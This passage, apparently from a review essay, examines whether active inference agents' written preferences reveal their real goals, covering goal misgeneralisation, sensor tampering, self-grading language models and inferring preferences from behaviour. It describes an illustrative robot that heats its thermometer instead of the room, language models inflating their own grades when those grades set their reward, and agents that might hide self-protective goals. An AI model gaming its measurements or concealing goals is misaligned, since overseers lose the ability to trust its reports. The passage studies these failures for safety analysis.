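The researchers then gave a similarly bad model to an agent that used expected free energy and kept learning. It tumbled for about 900 steps, while the information it expected to gain from tumbling gradually fell. Eventually running scored better, so the agent tried it, found that it kept the agent facing up, and continued. The information term was strong enough here to overcome the mistake, unlike for the robot with C at 0.9 and 0.1. Acting at random also prevented bad bootstraps in this small world, though Tschantz and colleagues expect random action to be inefficient in more complex ones.

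The experiment also shows that C affects what an agent learns. Agents that minimised expected free energy ended up with less accurate models than those that sought only information or acted at random, but they needed less training to find the source. They had learned mostly about running up the gradient, which was what finding the source required. When the researchers reversed the preferences before training, the agents learned mostly about running down the gradient. If an engineer reversed an agent's preferences after training, the agent might therefore have learned little about how to satisfy the new ones.

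An auditor who checks an agent's predictions only against the agent's own experience could easily miss a bad bootstrap. The agents that pursued only pragmatic value had the least accurate models overall, yet they were the best at predicting the results of the actions they chose. The auditor would need to test the agents' predictions about actions they seldom took.

### Routes an agent has hardly tried

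Ignorance can also make a bad policy look attractive, as happened in Torresan and colleagues' three-by-three grid. The agents could see which tile they were on but had to learn where each move would take them. The researchers assigned each of the four versions of C to ten agents and ran them for 200 episodes. The agents planned four moves ahead, and only six of the 256 possible sequences of moves led from the top left corner to the bottom right.

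The agents with sharp preferences and an intermediate target for each step all reached the corner from the eighth episode onwards, but they learned less about the grid because they settled on one route and had little reason to try others. Agents without intermediate targets eventually discovered all six routes. Their success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50 but then recovered, with at least 60 per cent of them reaching the corner in most episodes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without intermediate targets might cope better if something blocked a route, though they did not test this.

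Some of the failures happened because agents without intermediate targets gave good scores to routes they hardly knew. For example, suppose C gives 0.92 to the corner and 0.01 to each of the other eight tiles. Risk, the divergence between the agent's predictions and C, is 0.08 nats for a confident prediction of the corner and 4.61 for a confident prediction of any other tile. If the agent gives all nine tiles equal odds, the risk is 1.91. A familiar route to the corner passes through three other tiles first, so its total risk is 13.9. An unknown route, for which the agent gives all tiles equal odds at each of the four steps, has a total of only 7.6. With an intermediate target for each step, the total for the intended route falls to 0.3, so the unknown route no longer scores better.

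F, which measures how badly a policy accounts for the agent's observations, counted against these unfamiliar routes, but not always by enough. Torresan and colleagues point out that the low risk works like an additional drive to explore, because an agent that takes an unfamiliar route finds out where it goes. The probabilities of some of the failing routes did decline from about episode 160. So someone who read C would correctly conclude that the agent was aiming for the corner, but would not expect it to abandon a route that already led there.

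### A mistaken belief or a different goal

The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had learned its behaviour from reward. An active inference agent with an explicit preference for coins could at first behave the same way if it had learned that coins lie at the right-hand end. Suppose each level has one coin, at the left or right end, and the agent starts in the middle, where it can't see either end. C gives "coin" 0.9 and "no coin" 0.1. The agent starts with a count of 1 for each end, then plays 100 levels with the coin on the right, so its counts become 101 for the right and 1 for the left.

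Now someone puts the coin on the left in every level. The agent goes right nine times out of ten, as does an agent whose C assigns probability 0.9 to being at the right-hand end. But whichever end the first agent visits, it learns where the coin was and adds 1 to its count for the left.

| Levels played since the coins moved | Goes right: prefers coins, expected them on the right | Goes right: prefers the right-hand end |
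|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 90% |
| 300 | 25% | 90% |

The coin-seeking agent changes slowly because it treats every earlier level as equally good evidence about the present one. An agent that allowed for sudden changes could learn faster. The agents in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* used a rule that could move old counts back towards their starting values if the chances of a payout seemed to have changed.

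A quicker test is to let the agent keep moving after it reaches the empty right-hand end. If the agent that prefers the coin knows that every level has one coin, it infers that the coin is on the left and usually turns round. The agent that prefers the right-hand end usually stays. Showing the agent the coin at the start would also work, provided its A connected the sight of a coin with the coin's position. The original CoinRun agent ignored coins it could see, whereas an active inference agent with that A would go to the coin nine times out of ten in the first level.

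The coin-seeking agent's effective goal is the coin even while it runs the wrong way, because it changes direction once it learns that the coin has moved. Better evidence about the coin will correct its mistaken belief but will not change an agent that prefers the right-hand end. In this case, an inspector could learn the agent's goal from C but not from its first few moves.

Sometimes further observation doesn't distinguish the two. If the designer has switched learning off, as Tschantz and colleagues did for their test, the coin-seeking agent will go right nine times out of ten in every new level, however many times it finds nothing there. An agent may also have a belief that accounts for its failures. Suppose C is about having a coin rather than seeing one, and the agent believes that its coin detector never works at the right-hand end, so it learns nothing from an empty reading there.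 If it always takes the best-scoring policy, it will keep going right and never visit the left-hand end, where it could discover its mistake.

We can't separate belief from preference using a single set of choices either. An agent that is 99 per cent sure the coin is on the right, with a preference ratio of 9 to 1, goes right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that is 75 per cent sure, with a ratio of 74 to 1, does the same. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review, makes the general point that any behaviour is optimal under some combination of prior beliefs and utilities.

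Varying the situation can still help researchers separate a player's beliefs from its preferences. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe an earlier brain-scanning experiment with their game of small and large offers, in which they changed the size of the small offer and the length of the game. They estimated separately what each player believed about the chances of gaining or losing an offer, how much the player valued one outcome over another, and the player's precision. With an artificial agent, an inspector who can read the whole model doesn't need to estimate any of this, because the preference for coins and the lopsided counts are in different arrays.

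### What a preferred reading refers to

If C refers to a sensor reading, even an agent with correct beliefs may satisfy its preferences in a way its designer did not intend. Suppose an owner wants a room at 20°C and gives the robot a C that assigns 0.95 to a thermometer reading of 20°C and 0.05 to any other reading. The robot can turn on a heater, which warms the room to 20°C nine times out of ten, or press a heat pad against the thermometer, which always makes it read 20°C. The thermometer is accurate unless the pad is touching it.

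The pad has the higher pragmatic value, by 0.29 nats. But with the heater on, the robot could learn from the reading whether the room was warm, an information gain of 0.33 nats. It would learn nothing about the room from a padded thermometer. The robot therefore narrowly favours the heater, so in this case its preference for informative observations protects the owner from tampering.

If the owner writes 0.99 instead of 0.95, the pad's pragmatic advantage rises to 0.46 nats and the robot favours the pad, so the protection disappears. The switch happens when the preferred reading is assigned about 26 times the probability of the other reading. Stronger preferences, which keep a robot from being distracted by screens, can therefore make it more likely to tamper with its sensors. If the heater always worked, neither policy would provide information and both would guarantee the preferred reading,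 so the robot would use the pad half the time however strong its preferences were.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a related result for agents that maximise reward. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) The proof assumes that reward depends only on observations, that an agent can always tamper to get the maximum reward of 1, and that every honest action yields at most r on average, where r is below 1. After an honest action, an agent can at best get the maximum reward from then on, so it falls at least 1 − r short of an agent that always tampers. Tampering is therefore always better, however much or little the agent cares about later rewards.

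They then trained two small language models on three tasks and, in one condition, used each model's grade for its own answer as its reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. When the models still graded themselves but the grades did not affect their reward, the grades were less inflated, though still considerably so for summaries.

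Comparable tests on active inference agents are hard to find. The proof doesn't carry over directly, since an active inference agent also values information, which is why the robot with the weaker preferences chose the heater. But the arrangement that Africa and Ting warn about is common in active inference. According to Torresan and colleagues, researchers who put active inference agents into standard reinforcement learning environments often treat the reward signal as the preferred observation. C then refers to a score, and any action that raises the score satisfies the preference.

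The owner could instead define C over states, with a probability of 0.95 on the room being at 20°C. The robot's model predicts that the pad would leave the room cold, so the robot now uses the heater 95 per cent of the time. This works only if the model distinguishes a warm room from a warm thermometer.

Suppose the model has no state for a padded thermometer, and the robot has to learn what the pad does. It starts with a count of 1 for "warms the room" and 1 for "doesn't", and under its A the thermometer is 95 per cent reliable. It tries the pad, reads 20°C and infers that the room is probably warm. It adds 0.95 to the first count and 0.05 to the second, so its estimate that the pad warms the room rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Each further try raises the estimate, until the robot chooses the pad over the heater and the room stays cold. An inspector would still find the right preference in C. Unlike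 the agent that expected coins on the right, this robot gets a confirming observation every time it makes the mistake, so it would need a second sensor to discover its error.

### Which preferences a sensor allows

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that a designer often cannot translate between a C written over observations and one written over states. They treat preferences as a target distribution over both states and observations. To derive the usual versions of expected free energy from a single definition, they need to assume that the target has the same likelihood, A, as the agent's model. The preferences over observations must then be ones that A would produce from some set of preferences over states.

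Suppose the robot has a cheap sensor that reads "warm" or "cold" and is right 80 per cent of the time in both a warm room and a cold one. If the preferences over states give a warm room a probability of x, they imply a probability for the reading "warm" of

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x

The probability of a "warm" reading is 0.2 when x, the probability of the warm state, is 0, and 0.8 when x is 1. No distribution over states can produce a preference for "warm" readings 95 per cent of the time, because x would have to be 1.25. In Champion and colleagues' example, the sensor is right 60 per cent of the time and the designer wants a particular reading 80 per cent of the time, so the calculation gives the two states "probabilities" of 2 and −1. The restriction disappears if each state produces its own reading without error.

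A robot can still use 0.95. Champion and colleagues stress that ordinary agents with tables of probabilities work well with preferences over observations alone, or over states alone. Given a choice between a certainly warm room and a certainly cold one, the robot with 0.95 on the reading "warm" would pick the warm room 85 per cent of the time. The problem arises when an agent needs both kinds of preference, or when an inspector wants to know what the 0.95 implies about the room. The inspector can infer that the robot favours warm rooms, but no valid distribution over rooms corresponds to the 0.95.

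Even when a translation exists, the two versions may lead to different behaviour. A preference of 0.9 for a warm room corresponds to 0.74 for the reading "warm". Choosing between certain warmth and certain cold, a robot with the first preference picks warmth 90 per cent of the time. A robot with the second picks it only 65 per cent of the time, because the unreliable sensor makes the two rooms look more alike. Champion and colleagues leave open whether agents behave differently under the two versions. They do in this example, so an inspector needs to know which version the agent uses as well as the numbers in C.

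Champion and colleagues think it is safer, in this respect, to define preferences over states, because those are always valid. This may be difficult when a neural network has learned the states and nobody knows what they mean. With preferences over observations, learning can also make a valid C invalid. If the robot learned that its sensor was right only 70 per cent of the time, the implied probability of the reading "warm" could no longer exceed 0.7. No preferences about the room could then imply the 0.74 in C, although nobody had changed that number.

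## Agents built from neural networks and language models

So far the robot's whole model has fitted into a few small tables. Tables would no longer work if an engineer replaced its lamp with a camera, because even a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, too many to write a row of probabilities for each. Deep active inference agents therefore use neural networks instead of tables.

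An encoder network turns each image into a probability distribution over latent states, which are lists of numbers that the network learns to use as summaries of its input. A decoder network predicts an image from a latent state. A transition network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Training adjusts all three to reduce variational free energy, F. Designs differ most in how the agent chooses its actions.

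### When the agent consults C

| Part | What it replaces | When C affects it | How it could lead the agent away from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | A | Usually only through the data the agent gathers | By losing a detail that C depends on |
| Transition network | B | Usually only through the data the agent gathers | By predicting the wrong results |
| Search over imagined futures | The calculation of G | At every decision | By neglecting some futures |
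| Critic | The calculation of G | During training | By giving wrong scores, or scores based on an old C |
| Policy network | The choice between policies | During training | By learning a rule that matched C only in training |

A faulty encoder or transition network gives the agent mistaken beliefs, whereas a critic or policy network could give it a different goal.

Agents that search still consult C. *Scaling active inference* (2019) describes agents whose goals are prior preferences over observations and which select policies by their expected free energy. But a search can include learned parts too. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, review an agent built by Fountas and colleagues, which they consider the most ambitious and complete of its kind. It explores a tree of imagined futures, and at each step it visits the action with the highest value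 of

−(average G so far) + c × q / (1 + n)

Here q is the probability that a learned policy network assigns to the action, n is the number of earlier visits, and c is a constant. The agent then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its number of visits.

Suppose the robot works this way and can see that the charger is on the left, but after months of going right its policy network gives "right" a q of 0.99. With C at 0.9 and 0.1, G is 0.11 for left and 2.30 for right. If c is 10 and the robot has visited each option once, the next three visits go to the right and all later ones to the left. A robot that stops searching after five visits therefore goes right 80 per cent of the time, and one that stops after a hundred goes right 4 per cent of the time. Both have the same C, but the first doesn't search for long enough to correct what its policy network has learned.

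An agent can avoid searching by using a critic, which learns during training to predict the expected free energy of each action, including what will follow later. The finished agent relies on these predictions, so editing C would not change its behavior until someone retrained the critic. In Champion and colleagues' agents, rewards determine the preferences as in Wei's formula, with ψ instead of λ measuring the preferences' strength. The environment supplies the rewards, which enter the critic's training targets, and the finished agent has no separate C to inspect.

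A policy network is a further step away from the explicit preferences, because it learns to imitate choices based on the critic's scores. Checking the critic isn't enough to rule out a wrong goal in the policy network. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation could occur even if a critic has learned the true value of every situation.

The first agent called "deep active inference" has a preference that is easy to find but plays no part in its decisions. In *Deep Active Inference*, Ueltzhöffer (2017) trained an agent to drive a car up a hill. The agent had no expected free energy. Instead, as Champion and colleagues explain, Ueltzhöffer reserved one number in the latent state for the car's position and fixed the transition network's prediction of that number at the target. Being elsewhere raised F, so training favoured a policy network that drove to the target. But that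 network chooses actions from the encoder's estimate of the current state, which contains the car's actual position. If an engineer moved the target after training, F would change but the car would still drive to the old target.

Champion and colleagues see another difficulty with this approach. In Pac-Man, the player must eat dots and avoid ghosts, but it is unclear how a designer could write that goal into a latent state when the agent sees only an image of the screen.

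An inspector may need to read an agent's code as well as the paper describing it. Champion and colleagues found that the mathematics for an agent by Millidge included hidden states, but the published code had none. The code seemed to replace the information term with the squared error of the agent's predictions. Someone who had read only the paper would have looked for a quantity that the agent didn't calculate.

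### The agent that kept choosing "down"

Champion and colleagues built agents one network at a time and tested them on dSprites, a set of images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent can move the shape up, down, left or right, and is supposed to take squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. When a shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent gets a reward that depends on how close the shape is to the correct corner. The reward is zero in the middle and negative on the wrong side. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 moves, the agent gets a reward of −1.

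The first two agents had no way to choose actions, so they moved at random and earned a total reward of about −7,000 over 500,000 training steps. A deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning agent, earned about 50,000. The researchers then added a critic and trained it on five objectives, four of them versions of expected free energy and the fifth reward alone. They combined each objective with three rules for choosing actions: always take the best-scoring action, usually take it but sometimes act at random, or sample actions using softmax. Only the agents that pursued reward alone solved the task, and even those failed when they used softmax. Adding a policy network made the results worse, as fourteen of the fifteen agents with one crashed because of numerical errors and the other did no better than chance.

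The agent trained on the main version of expected free energy chose "down" almost every time. An otherwise identical agent without the epistemic term also kept using left and right, and it solved the task. In another test, the researchers trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps, then added a percentage of the epistemic term. Adding as little as 1 per cent drastically reduced the total reward.

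Champion and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with how they calculated this term, which measures the divergence between what the transition network predicts and what the encoder infers once the next image arrives. The agent minimises G, so it benefits when the two agree. Choosing "down" repeatedly trains the transition network to predict the effects of "down", which reduces the divergence and makes the agent favour "down" even more. The trained network's predictions were indeed confident for "down" and very uncertain for the other three actions. "Down" is also the best choice for an agent that uses only one action, since it earns zero on average, while an agent that never crosses the bottom edge gets −1.

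This resembles the bad bootstrap in the simulated bacterium, except that there the information term rescued the agent and here it caused the problem. The difference seems to come from one substitution. The epistemic part of G begins as the average of

ln Q(s|π) − ln P(s|o)

where Q(s|π) is the agent's prediction of the state and P(s|o) is its belief after the observation. If that belief comes from updating the prediction by Bayes' rule, this average can't be above zero, so information lowers G. Champion and colleagues follow a formula common in deep active inference and replace P(s|o) with the encoder's estimate. The result is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be below zero, so the term can only raise G.

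The substitution would matter at the robot's original fork. Suppose the lamp identifies the new charger's condition correctly 99 times in 100, so one reading moves the robot's belief from 50/50 to 99/1. The usual information gain is 0.64 nats, which lowers G for the right corridor to 0.57, compared with 0.98 for the left. The robot goes right 60 per cent of the time. The substituted term is the divergence of 50/50 from 99/1, which is 1.61 nats, and it raises G for the right corridor to 2.82. The robot now goes right only 14 per cent of the time, because it avoids the surprise of an informative reading.

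One of the other versions looks closer to the usual idea of information gain, since it favours actions that turn an uncertain prediction into a confident belief. It also failed, but the result is largely inconclusive. Training broke down numerically a little over halfway through when the agent used the rule that sometimes acts at random, which had worked best for the reward-only agent. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right epistemic term for deep active inference is an open question. They also report that the agent by Fountas and colleagues, which uses search and a different formula, solves dSprites.

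The work later appeared in *Neural Computation* as *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference: A Contrarian Information Gatherer* (2024). For this version, Champion, Grześ and colleagues tested stronger preferences by training agents with ψ between 1 and 5,000. The original critic predicted such large numbers poorly, so they also tried one with more layers. The best agents scored about 1.

| ψ | Reward only | Expected free energy | Reward only, deeper critic | Expected free energy, deeper critic |
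|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

It would be tempting to say that the agent had secretly acquired the goal of moving things down. But the written formula rewarded predictability, "down" was the most predictable action, and once the preferences were strong enough to outweigh the epistemic term, the agent moved shapes to the right corners. The objective was at fault. The agent also failed in the environment where it trained, so this was not goal misgeneralisation. (The check with ψ can't exclude a hidden goal in every network, because the researchers trained each agent afresh. It shows that training responded to the written objective.)

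Someone who read only the rewards would have expected this agent to head for the corners, but they could have predicted the problem by reading the whole formula, including its signs. Inspecting the networks would have helped less unless the inspector knew where to look. Under the rule that always takes the best-scoring action, the successful and unsuccessful twins had learned very similar internal representations, except in the layers that represent uncertainty.

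### Preferences over latent states

A person can tell what the dSprites rewards are for, but if C is defined over latent states, an inspector can read every number in it and still not know what the agent prefers.

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied an agent of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained its networks on 96,000 frames of expert driving, then fitted a probability distribution to the latent states from that driving. This distribution, a blend of five bell-shaped curves over 64 numbers, became C, the agent's preferences. To choose each action, the agent simulates hundreds of short drives, 12 to 15 steps long, and scores them using C along with other terms.

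The researchers had fitted C to driving without obstacles. To check whether it favoured a clear road, they compared the log probability it gave to clear scenes with that of scenes containing an obstacle. The scenes with an obstacle had the higher log probability, by 24.6 nats. The same was true with a higher-resolution camera, by 2.3 nats, and with a camera that also measured depth, by 68.1 nats. Fitting a distribution to good driving evidently does not ensure that it favours what made the driving good, in this case the absence of obstacles.

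Kwon and colleagues next reduced the preference for latent states that resembled obstacle scenes. The preferences then favored clear scenes by 1.1 nats, and by 133.1 nats when the researchers also trained the model to detect obstacles. If the robot preferred "charging" by 133 nats, it would hardly ever choose anything else, but the car still avoided no obstacles.

To find out why, the researchers used the obstacle detector as a probe and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random obstacle scene above a random clear one. Guessing would give 0.5. The detector scored 0.85 on latent states inferred from real images, 0.79 on states the agent had imagined one step ahead, and 0.71 on states imagined 15 steps ahead. The agent's latent states therefore contained information about the obstacle, but some of it was lost when the agent imagined driving on, and the agent scored these imagined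 states against C.

The epistemic term didn't help. It treated disagreement between the agent's five transition networks as a sign that there was something to learn. The disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, barely better than chance, because all five networks forgot the obstacle in the same way.

These results come from a single trained model, which Kwon and colleagues call a case study. They had trained the detector on states inferred from real images, so unfamiliar input could explain some of its decline. They argue that unfamiliarity alone would cause one drop at the first step, not a steady decline, though imagined states might also become less familiar with each step. The finding that the model completely failed to avoid obstacles doesn't depend on the detector.

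The size of the preferences is also hard to interpret in this agent. Before adding the preference score to the other terms, the program rescales it according to how much it varies among the imagined drives. Multiplying all the log preferences by ten would therefore leave the agent's choices unchanged, whereas it would change those of the robot choosing between a charger and a screen. This agent's choices depend instead on a set of weights outside C. The weight on an obstacle penalty was 0 for staying in lane and 40 for avoiding obstacles, and near an obstacle the program reduced the weight on C by up to 80 per cent. With these settings, and with the simulator supplying the obstacles' positions, the same trained model avoided all 28 obstacles. An inspector would learn more about this obstacle avoidance from the weights than from C.

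### Preferences written in sentences

If latent states are hard to read, a designer might write the preferences in English. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes doing this with a large language model. Wen thinks active inference is a good basis for safe AI, but argues that in complex environments its usual tables make preferences "no more transparent than neural network weights". This contradicts the claim by Albarracin and colleagues that a user can read the factors off the model's structure.

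Wen would replace A, B, C and D with sentences. In a puzzle about coloured grids, for example, B might include a statement that the "rotate" action turns a pattern clockwise by 90 degrees, and C might include "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases". The language model proposes plans and ranks them by reasoning in words about their expected free energy. It does this once in terms of information and preferences and again in terms of risk and ambiguity, repeating until the two analyses agree. Many such agents form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and each level passing preferences to the one below.

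An auditor would find these sentences easier to read than a distribution over 64 unnamed numbers, but they leave out the exact strength of each preference, which the tables give. "The robot prefers charging" could describe preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 or of 0.9 and 0.1. A robot with the first pair would favour the screen, while a robot with the second would favour the charger.

Requiring two analyses to agree is also a weaker check than it sounds. The two forms of G are mathematically equal, so a model that started with a wrong estimate and reasoned correctly would get the same wrong ranking from both. A model that had already chosen a plan might also be able to write two arguments for it.

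The larger problem is that the language model already has dispositions from its own training. In Wen's scheme, the model supplies the agent's stable knowledge, and replacing it creates a new generation of agents. The new agent could behave differently from the old one even if their written preferences were the same.

Suppose a language model controls the robot, a written sentence states a preference for charging, and the robot goes to the charger 90 times out of 100. To test whether the sentence causes this, an engineer can delete or reverse it. If the robot still goes 85 times without the sentence and 70 times with it reversed, then most of the behaviour has another cause, perhaps the training text in which robots need charging. By contrast, swapping the two numbers in C reversed the behaviour of the table-based robot whose model represented the new charger as dead.

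Wen's paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that the sentences would have this kind of control. Wen acknowledges that studies of how language models work challenge the assumption that natural language brings transparency. Wen also warns that Constitutional AI, a method that trains models to follow written principles, may teach a model to give "safe-sounding" responses that are unrelated to what it does. Wen believes active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees, but any such guarantees would apply only to an agent that actually minimises free energy, and a language model can write about minimising free energy without doing so.

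InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, competently answered questions that its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses a conjecture that this came from goal misgeneralisation and not from a badly specified reward. If so, a language model could bring a misgeneralised goal into any agent built on it, whatever prior preferences were written into C.

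The experiments by Africa and Ting are closer to Wen's design. In them, language models inflated their own grades when those grades were their reward. Wen's agents assess their own performance in writing, and higher-level agents may give more work to those with a record of low free energy. If they do, an agent would benefit from writing itself a good assessment. Africa and Ting's models were not active inference agents, but the incentive is similar.

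Wen also expects that agents may learn to protect themselves and manage resources strategically, and would require them to express any such goals openly as extensions of C. An inspector could read the goals an agent disclosed, but it would be harder to tell whether the agent had disclosed all of them, and more text from the same model can't settle that. Wen suggests evaluating the agents by how they respond to human feedback, how far they drift from their original constraints and how human-like their reasoning looks. The first two measures would be informative because they concern behaviour. The third could make matters worse, because reasoning can sound human and still have little to do with the choice it accompanies.

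A designer could avoid some of this by using the language model only to estimate the probabilities in A and B, and having an ordinary program calculate G from a numerical C. Editing C would then change the agent's choices predictably. The model's training could still bias its estimates, so an auditor would have to check them.

### Whether anyone has observed a misgeneralised goal

No published experiment appears to show goal misgeneralisation in an active inference agent. Among the closest results, Torresan and colleagues varied the preferences of agents in a grid, but those agents used C to choose their actions and their final goal never moved. Tschantz and colleagues' bacterium failed because it had wrong beliefs about its actions. The dSprites agent that kept choosing "down" never learned its task. Kwon and colleagues' car ran into obstacles because it lost track of them, not because it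 was skilfully pursuing another goal.

This is weak evidence that such agents are safe from goal misgeneralisation. An agent can only misgeneralise a goal after it has learned to do well in training, and many of the deep active inference agents that Champion and colleagues tested never did. Those that did either had no epistemic term or had preferences strong enough to outweigh it, so their critic worked much like the one in a deep Q-network. It would be surprising if deriving the reward from a preference distribution were enough to prevent such a critic from ever learning the wrong goal.

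## Whether one true goal can be identified, and how to test for it

An agent may have no goal separate from its beliefs. Both sides of the argument so far assume that it has a goal, and disagree about whether its written preferences reveal it. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, argues in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* that one can hardly separate beliefs from motivations in a mind that runs on prediction.

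The argument concerns human minds and rests on a model that Kulveit calls a best guess. In this model, part of the mind tracks a variable, such as hunger or social status, and predicts that it will be in a desirable state. When it isn't, the error creates a need to act. But the prediction can affect action only through the rest of the mind's model of the world, which contains many other beliefs. Someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may therefore act in ways that bring them about, and an observer would struggle to tell whether that person expects to fail or, in some sense, aims to.

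Kulveit gives a gentler example in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. Evolution has fixed people's expectation of a normal body temperature, so experience can't revise it. People also learn that they usually wear a sweater or jacket when it is 10°C outside. On a cold day they predict that they will have one on, so they pick one up as they leave. Kulveit says the learned belief "basically becomes something like a goal".

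Kulveit also doubts that a mind has a single goal. Decisions may come from many subsystems that bargain or get stuck in conflict, and those decisions need not maximise any one utility function. A reader commenting on the essay agrees that an agent's values are hard to infer, but denies that predictive processing makes them harder to infer. Standard decision theory already has a version of the problem, since some changes to an agent's probabilities and utilities cancel out and leave its choices the same.

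### Whether a separate C keeps goals apart from beliefs

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum reply to this kind of argument by distinguishing two theories. In the older one, an agent's goals are optimistic predictions held too firmly for evidence to revise, such as Kulveit's fixed expectation of body temperature. In the newer one, the agent scores policies by expected free energy, with its beliefs about the world in A and B and its preferences in C.

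Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but only ever encounters blue. It learns to expect blue, and this belief goes into A, while C still favours red. They conclude that the agent has distinct beliefs and desires because it can keep its preference while learning that the world doesn't satisfy it.

This is a good reply for agents like the robot, but it doesn't tell us whether a human brain contains anything like C. A designer can also tie preferences back to beliefs. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) proposes agents with several sets of preferences, habits and precisions, which they mix according to the situation they think they are in. For example, the robot might prefer charging by 9 to 1 in the daytime and not charging by 9 to 1 at night. If it is 75 per cent sure that it is daytime, the mixing rule gives a preference for charging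 of 3 to 1. An inspector would need to know how sure the robot is that it is daytime to work out what it currently prefers.

### Preferences that fit any behaviour

An observer can attribute a C to an agent that has none. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues claim that any agent meeting three assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences. The agent and its environment must evolve together as a random process. A sufficiently detailed description of the environment must determine what the agent observes and does. Finally, the possible histories must be countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

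The probability of a course of action, a, then satisfies

−ln P(a) = 𝔼[ln P(s | a) − ln P(s, o)]

where s and o are whole sequences of external states and observations, and 𝔼 averages over what would happen if the agent did a. (Every term also depends on the history so far, which the formula leaves out here.) The right-hand side is a form of expected free energy in which P(s, o) plays the part of the preferences. But P(s, o) is just the probability that those states and observations will occur, given how the agent tends to act. Da Costa and colleagues interpret it as the agent's preferences.

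Suppose a robot goes left to a charger seven times out of ten and right to a bare wall the other three, for unknown reasons. It ends up at the charger with probability 0.7, so under the theorem its preference for being there is 0.7. Going left then has an expected free energy of −ln 0.7, and softmax(−G) gives a 70 per cent chance of going left. This matches the robot's behaviour perfectly because the preference was derived from that behaviour. The same calculation would work for a marble that rolls into the left-hand tray seven times out of ten, if its direction counted as its action.

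An attributed preference can also conflict with a written one. The robot with the 0.99 habit drives to a bare wall eleven times out of twelve, so its attributed preference for the wall is about 0.92, while its C gives 0.9 to "charging". If an engineer reset the habit, the robot would go to the wall only one time in ten, and its attributed preference for the wall would drop to 0.1 even though nobody had changed C. The attributed preference summarises what the robot does under present conditions. It doesn't identify which part of the robot causes the behaviour, so we can't use it to predict what the robot will do after someone changes that part.

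Da Costa and colleagues say that they do not consider agents' representations, and offer the equivalence as a way to compare the assumptions behind different models. Wilson and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of characterising AI systems, "active inference-based or otherwise", by fitting models to their behaviour, as computational psychiatrists do with patients. They acknowledge that this method assumes the model resembles whatever generates the behaviour. For a neural network that chooses actions directly, researchers would have to establish that resemblance by other means.

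### What an observer can learn from choices

Knowing that a robot plans with C removes that difficulty, but its behaviour can still fit more than one goal. A robot that always goes left may prefer to charge and expect the charger on the left, or prefer to avoid charging and expect the charger on the right. If the preferences are 9 to 1 in each case and the robot is 95 per cent sure where the charger is, going left scores 1.98 nats better than going right in both cases. Showing the robot that the charger is on the left would distinguish the two goals, because it would then keep going left only if it preferred to charge.

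Preference strength and policy precision are harder to separate. When the options offer equal information, an observer can infer only the product of γ and the difference in log preference. Doubling γ and halving the log of the preference ratio (from ln 9 to ln 3, for example) therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In a single layout, a habit can produce the same behavior as either. The table gives the chance that each of three robots goes left.

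| Robot | Charger left, wall right | Charger left, one-bit screen right | Wall left, charger right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers charging 9 to 1, γ = 1, no habit | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| Prefers charging 3 to 1, γ = 2, no habit | 90% | 69% | 10% |
| Prefers charging 3 to 1, γ = 1, habit of 3 to 1 for left | 90% | 82% | 50% |

Replacing the wall with a screen that offers one bit of information reveals γ, because it divides the odds of going left by 2 to the power of γ. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1 for the robot with a γ of 2, but only halve for the other two robots. Moving the charger to the other side then shows the habit, which pulls the robot left wherever the charger is.

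To use this method, the observer has to know how much information the robot expects from the screen and know that the robot scores policies by the standard formula. The robot's habit also has to stay the same during the tests. Even then, the observer needs around 80 choices to reliably tell 82 per cent from 69 per cent.

### Recovering parameters from behaviour

Researchers who fit active inference models to people face the same problem with many more unknowns. Schwartenbeck and Friston explain in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* that a generative model maps hidden parameters to behaviour, so researchers can invert it to estimate the parameters from what someone did. *As One and Many* describes parameter recovery, a way to check whether such estimates are right. Researchers simulate behaviour with known parameters, fit the model to it, and see whether they get the known values back.

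Fitting a model to simulated behavior sometimes recovers the parameters that generated it. *When Feedback Matters* models how people remember words they have spoken or written. The researchers tried 81 combinations of two likelihood parameters, one for each condition, and simulated 90 trials per condition. The recovered values correlated with the true ones at 0.96 for both parameters. This is encouraging for estimates of an agent's beliefs, since likelihoods belong to A, but it doesn't show whether the agent's preferences, C, can be recovered.

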